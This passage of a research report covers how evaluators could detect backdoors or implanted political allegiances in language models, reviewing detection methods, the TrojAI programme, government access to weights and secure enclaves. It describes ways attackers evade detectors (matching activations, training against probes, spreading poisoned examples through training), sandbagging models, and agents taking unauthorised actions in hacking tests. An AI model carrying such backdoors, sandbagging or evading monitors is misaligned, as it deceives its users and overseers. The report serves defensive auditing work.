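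They also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the public one. They concluded that this can't hide the Harry Potter backdoor without damaging it. But in one setting the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, where an evaluator reading only the top ten would miss it. The backdoor also misfired on 8% of near misses, which might expose it in ordinary use. Even so, someone who wanted to influence a government for years might accept an allegiance that works about half the time.

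### Would these methods work on a frontier model?

All of these experiments used models much smaller than today's frontier systems. The sandbagging models and the AuditBench models had 70 billion weights, and most of the others had between 1 billion and 14 billion. Haselhorst and colleagues tested no models above 9 billion weights and none that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's comparison of internals for Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that size alone does not necessarily stop the methods from working, but the company had its own tools and checkpoints.

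The flaws that researchers plant may be easier to find than those a careful attacker would plant. Researchers usually add one behaviour in a short burst of training at the end, which makes the traces easy to detect. An attacker with access to a developer's training data could spread examples of the behaviour thinly through months of varied training. Attackers can also train against the detectors. Taylor and colleagues forbade their red team to do this because earlier work had shown that it can succeed, but the red team still confused the probes with double negatives.

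More capable models may also give better results. Cedar had learned to copy a weaker model and may have had no internal representation of hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues think that internal methods might work better on a model with a clearer understanding of its own deception. A broad loyalty would require such a model, so a probe might find more in its activations, but the model might also be better at resisting examination.

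Access is the more immediate obstacle. Every method here that relies on full activations would need AL3 in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, a level of access that neither CAISI nor UK AISI is publicly known to have had for a closed model. The two comparisons with an earlier version also need a checkpoint. If the model is closed, only the developer holds that checkpoint, which is a problem if the suspect works there. Using an open-weight model as a substitute would avoid this, but nobody has shown that one can be trained to match the activations of a much larger closed model. AuditBench used a published set of sparse autoencoders made for Llama, but an evaluator examining a closed model would have to train new ones or borrow the developer's.

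For each method, the table lists the least access an evaluator would need and the best published result. None of these results concerns a narrow allegiance to a person or group.

| Method | Least access required | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that has the model continue many varied texts (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Black-box, with control over the raw text | Found the hidden behaviour in 58.0% of runs |
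| Training on one worked example (Taylor and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Restored the hidden abilities of both sandbaggers, with some false alarms on innocent models |
| Activation oracle (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Activations | Found one behaviour in 14 of 16 runs, against 1 of 16 with chat alone |
| Linear probe (Anthropic's sleeper-agent study) | Activations | AUROC above 99%, with the trigger present |
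| Public substitute trained to match activations (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Activations from every layer, and a clean public model | Ranked the subject of one backdoor first out of 518 |
| Difference in activations (Minder and colleagues) | Activations of the model and a reference checkpoint, with permission to alter them | Broad subject of the fine-tuning identified for 91% of 33 models |
| Difference in weights (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Full weights of the model and a reference checkpoint | Flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations, with under 1% false alarms |
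| Trigger reconstruction (Microsoft) | Full weights | Caught 36 of 41 poisoned models, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones |
| Open investigation by a team (Marks and colleagues) | Full weights and training data, as given to the teams; the game did not test either alone | All three teams with this access found the hidden objective |

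## Government bodies that have held a model's weights

Government bodies have held the model weights that the deepest of these methods require, but rarely those of a leading closed model. They have also done different things with them. A government can store a model's weights, use the model for its own work, or audit it for hidden behaviour, and permission for one doesn't imply permission for the others.

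### TrojAI, a contest to find planted backdoors

The longest public search through models' weights, TrojAI, began before CAISI or UK AISI existed. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), assumes that an agency has received a model from an outside supplier and knows little about how it was trained. The agency has to decide whether the model contains a "trojan", the report's word for a backdoor. A government that suspects an implanted allegiance is in much the same position, except that it may not have the weights.

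NIST ran the tests and produced 19,264 models over the programme, about half of them with planted backdoors. It released part of each batch with the answers so that contestants, mostly universities and research firms, could build detectors. The contestants then sent their software to NIST, which ran it on isolated machines against models they had never seen and could not inspect by hand. The contest therefore measured automatic screening, but a government with one suspect model could also assign people to investigate it.

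Trigger inversion, which works backwards from a suspected result to an input that produces it, was arguably the most successful approach. The table gives its best result in each of six rounds. AUC is the same measure as the AUROC given earlier for probes, applied here to whole models, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Round | Kind of model | Models in the test | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 100 | 0.91 |
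| March 2021 | Classifiers of positive and negative text | 504 | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Detectors of objects in images | 144 | 0.96 |
| August 2023 | Agents that cross a grid | 296 | 1.00 |
| February 2024 | Detectors of malicious network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Language models based on Llama 2 | 12 | 1.00 |

PICCOLO, a detector from a team led by Purdue University, makes gradients usable on text by inserting a blend of every word in the vocabulary, in proportions that add up to one. Gradients then show which proportions to raise. The blend seldom settles on the exact trigger, so PICCOLO also checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words. It reached an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text models. But those models sorted or labelled text, so the search had a definite result to aim at, such as "positive", which a search for an allegiance would lack.

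The backdoor in the August 2023 round was more like an allegiance's activation condition. The models steered an agent across a grid while avoiding squares of lava, but the altered ones steered it into the lava when five lava squares in view formed a cross. Such a cross can occur by chance, so nobody has to insert a trigger, just as a member of the budget committee doesn't have to type a password. One team distinguished the altered models from the clean ones perfectly. However, the models were very small, and NIST had released 222 similar ones labeled as altered or clean. Nobody has a comparable collection of loyal and clean versions of a frontier model.

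### What TrojAI found about language models

Only 194 of the 19,264 models, or 1%, were in the rounds for large language models, and the biggest had 9 billion weights. In the April 2024 round, the best detectors from four teams ranked every backdoored model above every clean one among the 12 test models. If half the models had backdoors, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of doing this, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

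The backdoors were easy to find, though, because each tied a fixed phrase to a fixed response and the models had almost memorized both. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model with that trigger would complete the phrase after reading only "mercury".

BAIT, the Purdue team's winning detector, exploits this kind of memorisation. It takes a possible first token of the hidden response, adds it to the end of many ordinary prompts, and averages the probabilities the model gives to each next token. It keeps the most likely continuations and repeats. If a sequence stays highly probable whatever the prompts are about, the model has probably memorised it as a response. On 125 models, including three closed OpenAI models that the team had fine-tuned through the company's interface, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98.

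BAIT needs token probabilities but doesn't analyse the weights, so an evaluator could use it with grey-box access. Like Microsoft's scanner, it would be much less useful against an allegiance that has no fixed wording.

The perfect scores also depended on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. In a later experiment, researchers ran the four perfect detectors on models that NIST had left out because their triggers worked less reliably. Performance varied widely, and the worst result was about as good as guessing. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger implanted worked about 70% of the time, so it would have missed NIST's cut-off too. Detectors can still find unreliable backdoors, however. In an earlier round with question-answering models, the median detector's AUC was less than 0.05 lower on models with unreliable triggers.

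NIST later made its backdoors less mechanical. In some models, the trigger phrase produced a correct answer that then drifted into an advertisement for an invented product. The models wrote advertisements to suit the user's question, not just repeating those in their training data. This is the closest TrojAI came to an allegiance, since the models promoted a commercial interest in their own words. But the trigger was still a fixed phrase, and an advertisement is easier to spot than a slanted briefing. The final report's table of trigger-inversion results stops at the April 2024 round.

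The programme also tested whether researchers could find a backdoor by reading a model's internals. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a small question-answering model whose backdoor was triggered by the word "playfully", and compared the features that were active with and without that word. The features differed, but they differed as much with the harmless word "talkative", so the researchers could not conclude that they had found the backdoor. Linear probes were more effective. They detected a backdoor while it was active, as in Anthropic's work on sleeper agents, but the researchers had to know the trigger to build them.

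Statistical analysis of the weights alone was fast and worked best on small models when contestants had reference models for comparison. In large models, a backdoor's effect on the weights became too faint to stand out. Clean models also caused false alarms because they sometimes learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". A search for implanted allegiances could likewise raise false alarms over accidental favouritism.

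Evaluators may be unable to remove a backdoor they have found. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* describes a round in which contestants' software had an hour to repair each of 21 models, without examples of the trigger. The models were based on Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights or Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion. According to the final report, complete removal remains an unsolved problem, and a repaired model may still have some of its backdoor. An agency that discovered an allegiance would therefore be safer replacing the model than repairing it.

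The final report calls today's language models a "security crisis". Attackers can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as a trigger, and there are too many possible inputs to search with the older methods. The programme did not cover larger frontier models, advanced reasoning models or AI agents. Among other measures, the report recommends that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body test models before using them in critical systems.

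### CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models

A government can examine an open-weight model without an agreement with the developer. Such work falls within CAISI's mandate, which covers backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems. CAISI is also part of the agency that ran the TrojAI tests.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest description of how CAISI uses such weights. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. That put it behind the frontier but far closer to it than any model in TrojAI. The assessment is public, though it is dated 8 July, after the administration had reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports.

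CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It chose the compressed version that Z.ai seems to provide to users, and reproduced two of the company's benchmark results to check that its setup worked. CAISI could therefore test the model without sending any prompts to Z.ai, though it warned that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results.

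All the tests in the assessment are behavioural. They measure ability in mathematics, science, programming and hacking, and whether the model refuses dangerous requests. CAISI also tried to hijack the model by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded. A hijacked model and a model with an implanted allegiance both serve someone other than the user, but only the hijacked model depends on instructions in the text it reads. Resistance to hijacking is therefore no evidence that a model is loyal to its user.

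CAISI did not report making even a simple change to the weights. It noted that anyone with a copy can remove a model's tendency to refuse requests, but it tested no version altered in this way. The assessment lists details as small as the types of graphics chip and the token limits, so CAISI would probably have mentioned it if it had analysed activations or compared the weights with another model's. It may have searched separately for backdoors and kept the results secret, since a government that found one in a Chinese model might not want whoever planted it to know.

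The same document shows that CAISI queried the American models it used for comparison (Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) through cloud services. For the capability tests, the models' external safeguards were off, but their refusal training was still in place. CAISI therefore had a potentially deeper view of the Chinese model than of the American ones.

CAISI also evaluated DeepSeek V4, another Chinese open-weight model, by running it on cloud-based chips instead of using DeepSeek's service. It estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by roughly eight months.

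### Tests for political narratives

The GLM-5.2 assessment contains no test of political slant, but CAISI has run such tests on other Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists censorship among the possible risks to developers, consumers and American national security. CAISI asked the models a set of questions and calculated the average share of relevant Chinese Communist Party talking points that their answers agreed with.

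CAISI later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. The model agreed with about 26% of the talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English, and showed minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic.

Of CAISI's published tests, these are the closest to a search for an allegiance, because they measure whether a model favours a named group. The slant also depends on a condition, the language of the question, so an evaluator who worked only in Spanish might have concluded that Kimi had almost none. But CAISI knew which group to ask about, and anyone who asked in Chinese could see the slant, so it is closer to ordinary bias. The answers alone can't show whether it came from Chinese source texts, a deliberate choice by the developer, or both.

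Because the weights are public, CAISI could have examined the model further, for example by comparing its activations when it answered the same question in Chinese and in Spanish. This might have shown whether the model registered a politically sensitive subject in both languages but treated it differently. The comparison might also have been uninformative, as happened when Haselhorst and colleagues looked for censorship in a DeepSeek model.

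### American open-weight models

Government-run searches have also used American open-weight models, but mainly as a base for altered versions. TrojAI's language models were modified from Llama and Gemma, and UK AISI's sandbagging game used modified versions of Llama.

Planting flaws in these models is a good way to test detectors, but it doesn't show whether the original model was clean. If somebody at Meta had implanted an allegiance in Llama before its release, the contest's "clean" and "backdoored" versions might both have inherited it.

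CAISI's remit on covert behaviour covers only adversaries' systems, so it has less reason to look for such behaviour in American models. Yet federal agencies seem more likely to build on Llama, an American model, than on GLM, a Chinese one. Zhong and Raghunathan's work on commercial open-weight models shows that outsiders can check them.

### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

The best-documented case of closed frontier weights inside a government facility involves Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The laboratory designs nuclear weapons, and a contractor manages it for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department. Under an agreement with the national laboratories, OpenAI planned to install o1 or another o-series model on Venado with Microsoft, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S.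 National Laboratories*. Scientists from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it.

Keating (2026), in the Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reported that an OpenAI representative came to Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases contained the weights of o3, according to a passage from the article that van der Weij quotes on the forum LessWrong. o3 was then one of OpenAI's most capable models. The company had released GPT-5 by 28 August, when Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on the supercomputer Venado, which was by then on a classified network.

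A government facility has stored the weights of a closed model that was at or near the frontier, and its scientists have used the model. No one has disclosed whether it has been audited. The laboratory says it plans to use the model for national security research, including work on how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats. NNSA (2025) also describes the installation as a way to speed up research. Neither announcement mentions examining the weights, recording activations, fine-tuning the model or searching it for hidden behaviour. Both were publicity for a scientific tool, so the omission is only weak evidence that nobody did these things.

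Scientists who use the model may also have no way to open the weight files. They might type prompts into a chat window while a few administrators control the machine, and the agreement with OpenAI might forbid everyone from analysing the weights. When Los Alamos National Laboratory announced the partnership, it said it had worked with OpenAI on AI safety and on assessing o1's reasoning. Such an assessment, however, needs only prompts.

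Computing power would be less of an obstacle. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor and graphics chips, and ranked as the world's nineteenth-fastest supercomputer in August 2025. Many of the methods researchers have tried on smaller models mostly involve running the model on several thousand texts and recording what happens inside it. The laboratory would also need software that exposes o3's activations, an earlier checkpoint for methods that compare two versions, and people who can interpret the results. The announcements do not mention OpenAI supplying a checkpoint or training data.

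An isolated copy gives an audit independence from the developer, and the government could also keep the copy when a new version arrives. If OpenAI had built the new model from the old one, the laboratory would have its own reference checkpoint and would not need the company to provide one.

A search for implanted allegiances is worthwhile because the model's users now include scientists who work on weapons, and an allegiance that slightly distorted their calculations could do a great deal of damage. One person told Keating they were surprised by how fast people became dependent on the model, and that dependence would make it disruptive to switch the model off for a long examination.

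### Other classified systems and regulators

The military also uses frontier models on other classified networks, but we can't infer from this who holds the weights. The model may run in a cloud provider's data centre, in which case the government uses it without ever having held the weights.

The same uncertainty applies to official testing under CAISI's May 2026 agreements, the August framework and the executive order that gave the NSA its role.

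The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would give the Energy Department a clearer right to inspect models. Los Alamos, one of the department's laboratories, can already hold a closed model on a classified machine.

There is no public record that the European Commission has used its own power to request weights.

### Case by case

In the table, "documented" means that a public account confirms the point, and "undisclosed" means that no public account settles it. The table doesn't use "denied", which would mean that an official or company had stated that inspection was forbidden or that no search took place, because none of the accounts above contains such a statement.

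| Case | Did the body hold the weights? | Was the model at the frontier? | Could the body inspect it freely? | Did it search for hidden behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARPA and NIST, TrojAI | Documented | No; at most 9 billion weights | Documented | Documented, for backdoors that NIST had planted |
| UK AISI, sandbagging game | Documented | No; at most about 70 billion weights | Documented, within the game's rules | Documented, for sandbagging that a red team had planted |
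| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Documented | Near it; about six months behind | Documented; the weights are public | Undisclosed; the published tests are behavioural and do not cover backdoors |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 | Documented | Near it; about eight months behind | Documented; the weights are public | Undisclosed |
| CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking | Undisclosed, but the weights are public | Near it | Documented; the weights are public | Documented for political narratives, through questions; otherwise undisclosed |
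| Los Alamos, OpenAI's o3 | Documented | Yes, or close to it, on delivery | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| US reviewers, August 2026 framework | Undisclosed | Yes, by the framework's reported terms | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| European Commission, AI Act | No public record of a request for weights | The power covers frontier models | Entitled to request access to weights and internals | No public record |

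## Ways to give deep access while protecting the weights

OpenAI's delivery of o3 to Los Alamos was unusual. Developers have four main reasons to keep evaluators away from a model's internals: someone might steal the weights, learn trade secrets or misuse a version without safeguards, and supervising evaluators takes staff time. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others, and several arrangements let evaluators examine a model more deeply without taking away a copy of its weights.

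### Four objections from developers

Theft is the most serious worry, because nobody can recall a stolen model. In February 2023 Meta sent its new language model, LLaMA, to approved outside researchers, and somebody posted the full weights on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives this as an example of accidental exposure. The leak is a good argument against sending out copies, but a weaker one against letting evaluators read activations from a model that stays on the developer's servers. None of the study's other examples involves an evaluator stealing a closed model, though a company might not disclose such a theft.

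Trade secrets can leak through narrower openings. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could work out a model's size from its token probabilities. A model typically computes its logits *z* by multiplying the *d* activations of its last layer, *h*, by a fixed table of weights, *W*:

z = W h.

However large a model's vocabulary, its lists of logits all lie in a space of at most *d* dimensions, where *d* is the width of its hidden layers. Someone who collects more than *d* lists can therefore usually calculate *d*. An evaluator who receives raw activations can find *d* by counting the numbers in one activation vector. A developer can avoid revealing *d* by returning only the results of an analysis. Training data and methods are more valuable to a competitor than *d*, and evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

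An evaluator could also misuse a model without safeguards, for instance to plan a cyberattack. The best evidence for caution is an accident on 25–28 July, when agents run by UK AISI took 19 unauthorised actions during hacking tests (eSecurity Planet, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, 2026). The agents had internet access and no cyber safeguards. On 1 October UK AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained. A search for an implanted allegiance can mostly use ordinary texts, and it seldom needs internet access or a model without cyber safeguards, so the risk of misuse is a weak objection to giving evaluators deep access for that purpose.

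Staff time is harder to save. Developers have to build the protections and oversee the evaluators, and may have few employees with the right experience. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms and a single liaison officer, as other industries do. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic made time for weekly or even daily contact with government testers on work that improved their safeguards, but they might be less willing to do so for a search that could embarrass them.

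### What the RUSI study found

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and civil society, through three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and through individual consultations. Google supported the project. The study covers private evaluators' access to closed models and leaves out government regulators, so its findings apply to CAISI and UK AISI only by analogy.

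According to the study, developers decide on access case by case, security requirements are inconsistent, and nobody has agreed what "adequate" access means. As a result, developers restrict access out of caution, and evaluators lack information they need. Definitions of the access levels also differ between papers. The study borrows the levels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues, but moves a model's raw written reasoning from AL1 to AL2 and adds the full weights to AL3. A contract that promised "AL2" access could therefore be read in two ways.

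Hurel and colleagues also rate how much each kind of access contributes to risks such as theft, tampering and stolen passwords. They rate permission to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous and permission to send prompts as among the least. The ratings are expert judgements that they call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. They also treat reading activations and reading weights as one kind of access, which they rate as a high theft risk. Only the weights let a thief copy a model exactly, so this combined rating is a poor reason to refuse access to activations alone.

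The study recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers agree on terms and on which tests need which access. It also recommends that they adopt common security practices, including vetted staff, accounts that expire automatically and secure enclaves, and that they share information about security incidents so that future ratings can be based on data.

These measures would help against an outside thief. But the study makes developers responsible for every technical control and recommends logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions, which could tip off a suspect inside the company.

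### An interface to the model's internals

In the first of four possible arrangements, the weights stay on the developer's servers. An evaluator sends a prompt and names a layer. The server runs the prompt, copies out that layer's activations and returns them. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that UK AISI has already built open-source software for the copying, called vllm-lens. It attaches small pieces of code, called hooks, to a model's layers.

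Alternatively, the server could run an analysis that the developer has approved and return only the result. Suppose evaluators wanted to compare two versions of a model by the method of Minder, Dumas and colleagues, and each layer had 10,000 activations per token. The raw activations from one layer of both versions, for the first five tokens of 10,000 texts, would be a billion numbers. The method uses only the average difference at each token position, which is 50,000 numbers in total, and a developer should be much more willing to release those.

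Evaluators could use such an interface for linear probes and, if it also let them change activations, for steering. The developer would have to build and maintain it, and limit how much data each evaluator could extract. Parts of it already exist commercially, since customers can fine-tune some closed models through an interface. There is no public record of a developer giving a government body activations from a closed model in this way.

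### Work on the developer's premises

Evaluators could instead work on the developer's premises. The developer would vet them, give them temporary accounts on company machines, perhaps escort them, and check what they took out. Charnock and colleagues point out that such safeguards are routine in other industries, citing examples such as banking and medicines regulators.

Evaluators working on site could in principle use every method, including those that need the weights or a reference checkpoint. They could also search the training data and question the people who assembled it, which makes this the best arrangement for finding out who did what. However, it would take a great deal of staff time on both sides, and the evaluators would lose secrecy because their prompts and code would run on the company's computers.

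It is unclear whether outside evaluators have had direct access to model weights. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), by Trask, Messing and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, says that many evaluators receive such access for high-stakes work such as probing activations, but it names none. It adds that this access tends to go to people with deep relationships with the developer, such as its own employees. Outsiders may therefore have had deeper access than the public record shows, but the passage doesn't establish that any government body has.

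### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read its memory. The chip encrypts that memory with a new key each time it starts. The chip also has a permanent signing key, derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone verify the chip's signatures. As the enclave starts, the system hashes each layer of software, and the chip signs the hashes. A remote user can use this signed report, called an attestation, to check what software is running before sending it any secrets.

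Trask, Messing and colleagues describe how a developer and an evaluator can use an enclave together:

1. One of them rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. This gives that party the power to switch it off, but no view inside.
2. Both check the attestation.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator uploads the prompts and the code that analyses the answers.
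4. Each reviews the other's code. Either may hide parts of it, provided that the hidden parts can use only an agreed list of functions, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the code, sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them, and shuts down.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this on a very small scale in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that the pilot used the public model GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of UK AISI's secret questions. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The researcher could see GPT-2's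 whole architecture, which a real developer would want to hide. The pilot tested the procedure and did not give UK AISI access to any version of Claude.

On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that used real secrets. The company put the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small closed model, into an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, tested the model with unpublished prompts on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own prompts on harmful content specific to Singapore. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or answers. Both tests relied on the model's outputs alone.

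Evaluators can also read activations inside an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the platform, describe a test in which Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, on eight graphics chips with vllm-lens attached. With the vllm-lens hooks in place, the enclave slowed the model by 33% to 38%, compared with 5% to 7% in ordinary use. The slowdown was larger because the hooks stop the model from using a shortcut in which the graphics chip replays a recorded list of instructions. Losing the shortcut slows the model considerably even without an enclave. In one comparison, a run that normally took 0.45 seconds took 1.57 seconds with the hooks and 2.17 seconds with the hooks inside an enclave.

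A fivefold slowdown is acceptable for a method that needs only 10,000 short texts. It also improves on the prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025), which used enclaves without graphics chips and cost 21.7 times as much as running a model on graphics chips. GLM-5.1 had no secrets to protect, but the test suggests that a model's size need not rule out this kind of audit. Larger clusters may also leak information. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of a model's design.

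Pour Demain's design would also let evaluators steer a model and compute gradients with respect to its inputs. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a similar interface, with controls on what leaves the enclave. It judges the underlying technology ready for use, but the interface still needs building and testing.

Enclaves are awkward for open-ended investigation because their guarantees depend on code that both sides have already inspected. Each time an investigator wants to follow up a surprising result, the new code may need another round of approval. *INTCC* (2026) offers a possible remedy, in which analysts write code freely in one section while a second, attested section holds the secrets and releases results only through approved functions. Those functions still need approval, and a developer with something to hide could refuse it.

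### A copy in a classified facility

The developer can also deliver the weights, with the software to run them, to a secure government site. Staff there load the model onto machines with no outside connection, and cleared evaluators test it without the developer seeing their prompts. If the agreement allows it, the evaluators can also fine-tune the model, reconstruct triggers from its weights and investigate anything unusual.

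To host a model itself, the government has to pay for powerful computers and find specialists with security clearances, and somebody has to deliver every new version. The developer can no longer, in practice, take the model back. OpenAI accepted that risk at Los Alamos, but for scientific work. There is no public record of anyone using this arrangement to search a closed model for an implanted allegiance.

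The table compares what the four arrangements would allow if the developer cooperated.

| Method | Interface | On site | Enclave | Classified copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes and other readings of activations | Yes | Yes | Yes; tried on an open-weight model | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | In principle | Yes |
| Comparison with a reference checkpoint | If the developer runs both versions | Yes | If the developer loads both versions | If the developer delivers both, or the site keeps older versions |
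| Analysis of the weights | Only as an analysis the developer runs | Yes | Only with code the developer approves | Yes |
| Search of the training data | Only through a separate search tool | Yes | Only with code the developer approves | Only if the developer delivers the data |
| Following up surprises | Within the interface's limits | Yes, but the developer can watch | Slow | Yes, unobserved |

### When the developer is the suspect

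Most of these protections guard the developer against the evaluator, but an evaluator searching for an implanted allegiance may also need protection from the developer. If the allegiance were to the company's own chief executive, the company could show evaluators a clean copy of the model while its customers used a disloyal one. It could also return activations from the clean copy, or read the evaluators' prompts to learn whom they suspected. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

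Evaluators who hold the weights can compute a hash and compare it with the hash of the model in service. Evaluators who work through an interface can't rely on this, because a dishonest server could send the right hash while running the wrong model. Attested hardware can close the gap if both the audit and the public service use it:

1. The audit enclave loads the weights W and computes their hash, h = H(W). It signs h together with the hashes of its software and a random number that the evaluator has just chosen. The random number stops the developer from reusing an old report.
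2. The evaluator checks the signature and examines the model. The software that copies out activations is among the hashed layers, so the evaluator can confirm that it is the agreed version and is reading the model whose hash is h.
3. Each server that answers customers also runs in an enclave and signs the hash of its own weights, h′.
4. A customer's software checks that h′ = h. It then encrypts the conversation with a key included in the signed report, so that the developer can't divert it to another machine.

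The third step is the furthest from current practice. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for serving models from enclaves. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the company has also committed to a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign each output so that a user could trace it to a particular set of weights. This would also protect Anthropic, since it could expose an insider who had swapped the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has put in place.

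The Gemini pilot would not have satisfied an evaluator who suspected Google. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe a signed hash of the enclave's software, but no check that the weights inside matched those Google served to customers. An enclave's guarantees depend on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the user. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer, and its own services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders could not inspect some of Google's code, or rebuild the enclave's operating system to check it against the published source. AVERI knowingly accepted the uninspected code, which was reasonable when the main purpose was to keep test questions out of future training data.

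Evaluators who suspect the developer would do better to use machines it doesn't own. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret keys could forge its attestations, and the data centre's owner has the best opportunity to try. In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI warns users of the technology's limitations and remaining risks. Evaluators who suspected a government with power over the chip manufacturer would have less reason to trust any enclave.

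An easier check is possible when both the audit interface and the public service report token probabilities. The evaluator can send the same text to both, using an ordinary customer's account for the public service, and compare the probabilities. Differences larger than rounding errors would suggest different weights or settings. But this check can't expose a developer that uses the disloyal version only for selected customers, such as members of the budget committee.

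### Matching hashes and later updates

A matching hash proves only that two sets of weights are identical. If the evaluators missed an allegiance in the model they examined, a copy with the same allegiance would still pass the hash check.

Even if the hashes match, an instruction in the system prompt could make the model favour the governor, so the enclave also has to hash the prompt and the surrounding software. Developers may also serve one model in several compressed forms, each with its own hash. An enclave could compress the audited model itself and sign the hashes of both versions, which would show that one came from the other.

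Updates are a harder problem, because an updated model no longer matches the audited one. An agency could keep using the audited version, as a site with its own copy can, but it would miss improvements and security fixes. Otherwise, somebody has to examine each update before the agency adopts it. That should be easier than the first audit, since the audited version can serve as a reference checkpoint. An enclave could hold both versions and release only the differences between their activations, so the developer would not have to hand over either model.

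This comparison can't reveal an allegiance that the first audit missed. To find one, evaluators would need a checkpoint from before the tampering and some assurance of when the developer made it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could prove a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training. Similar records could date each checkpoint's hash, but the developer would have to start keeping them before anyone had reason to suspect the model.
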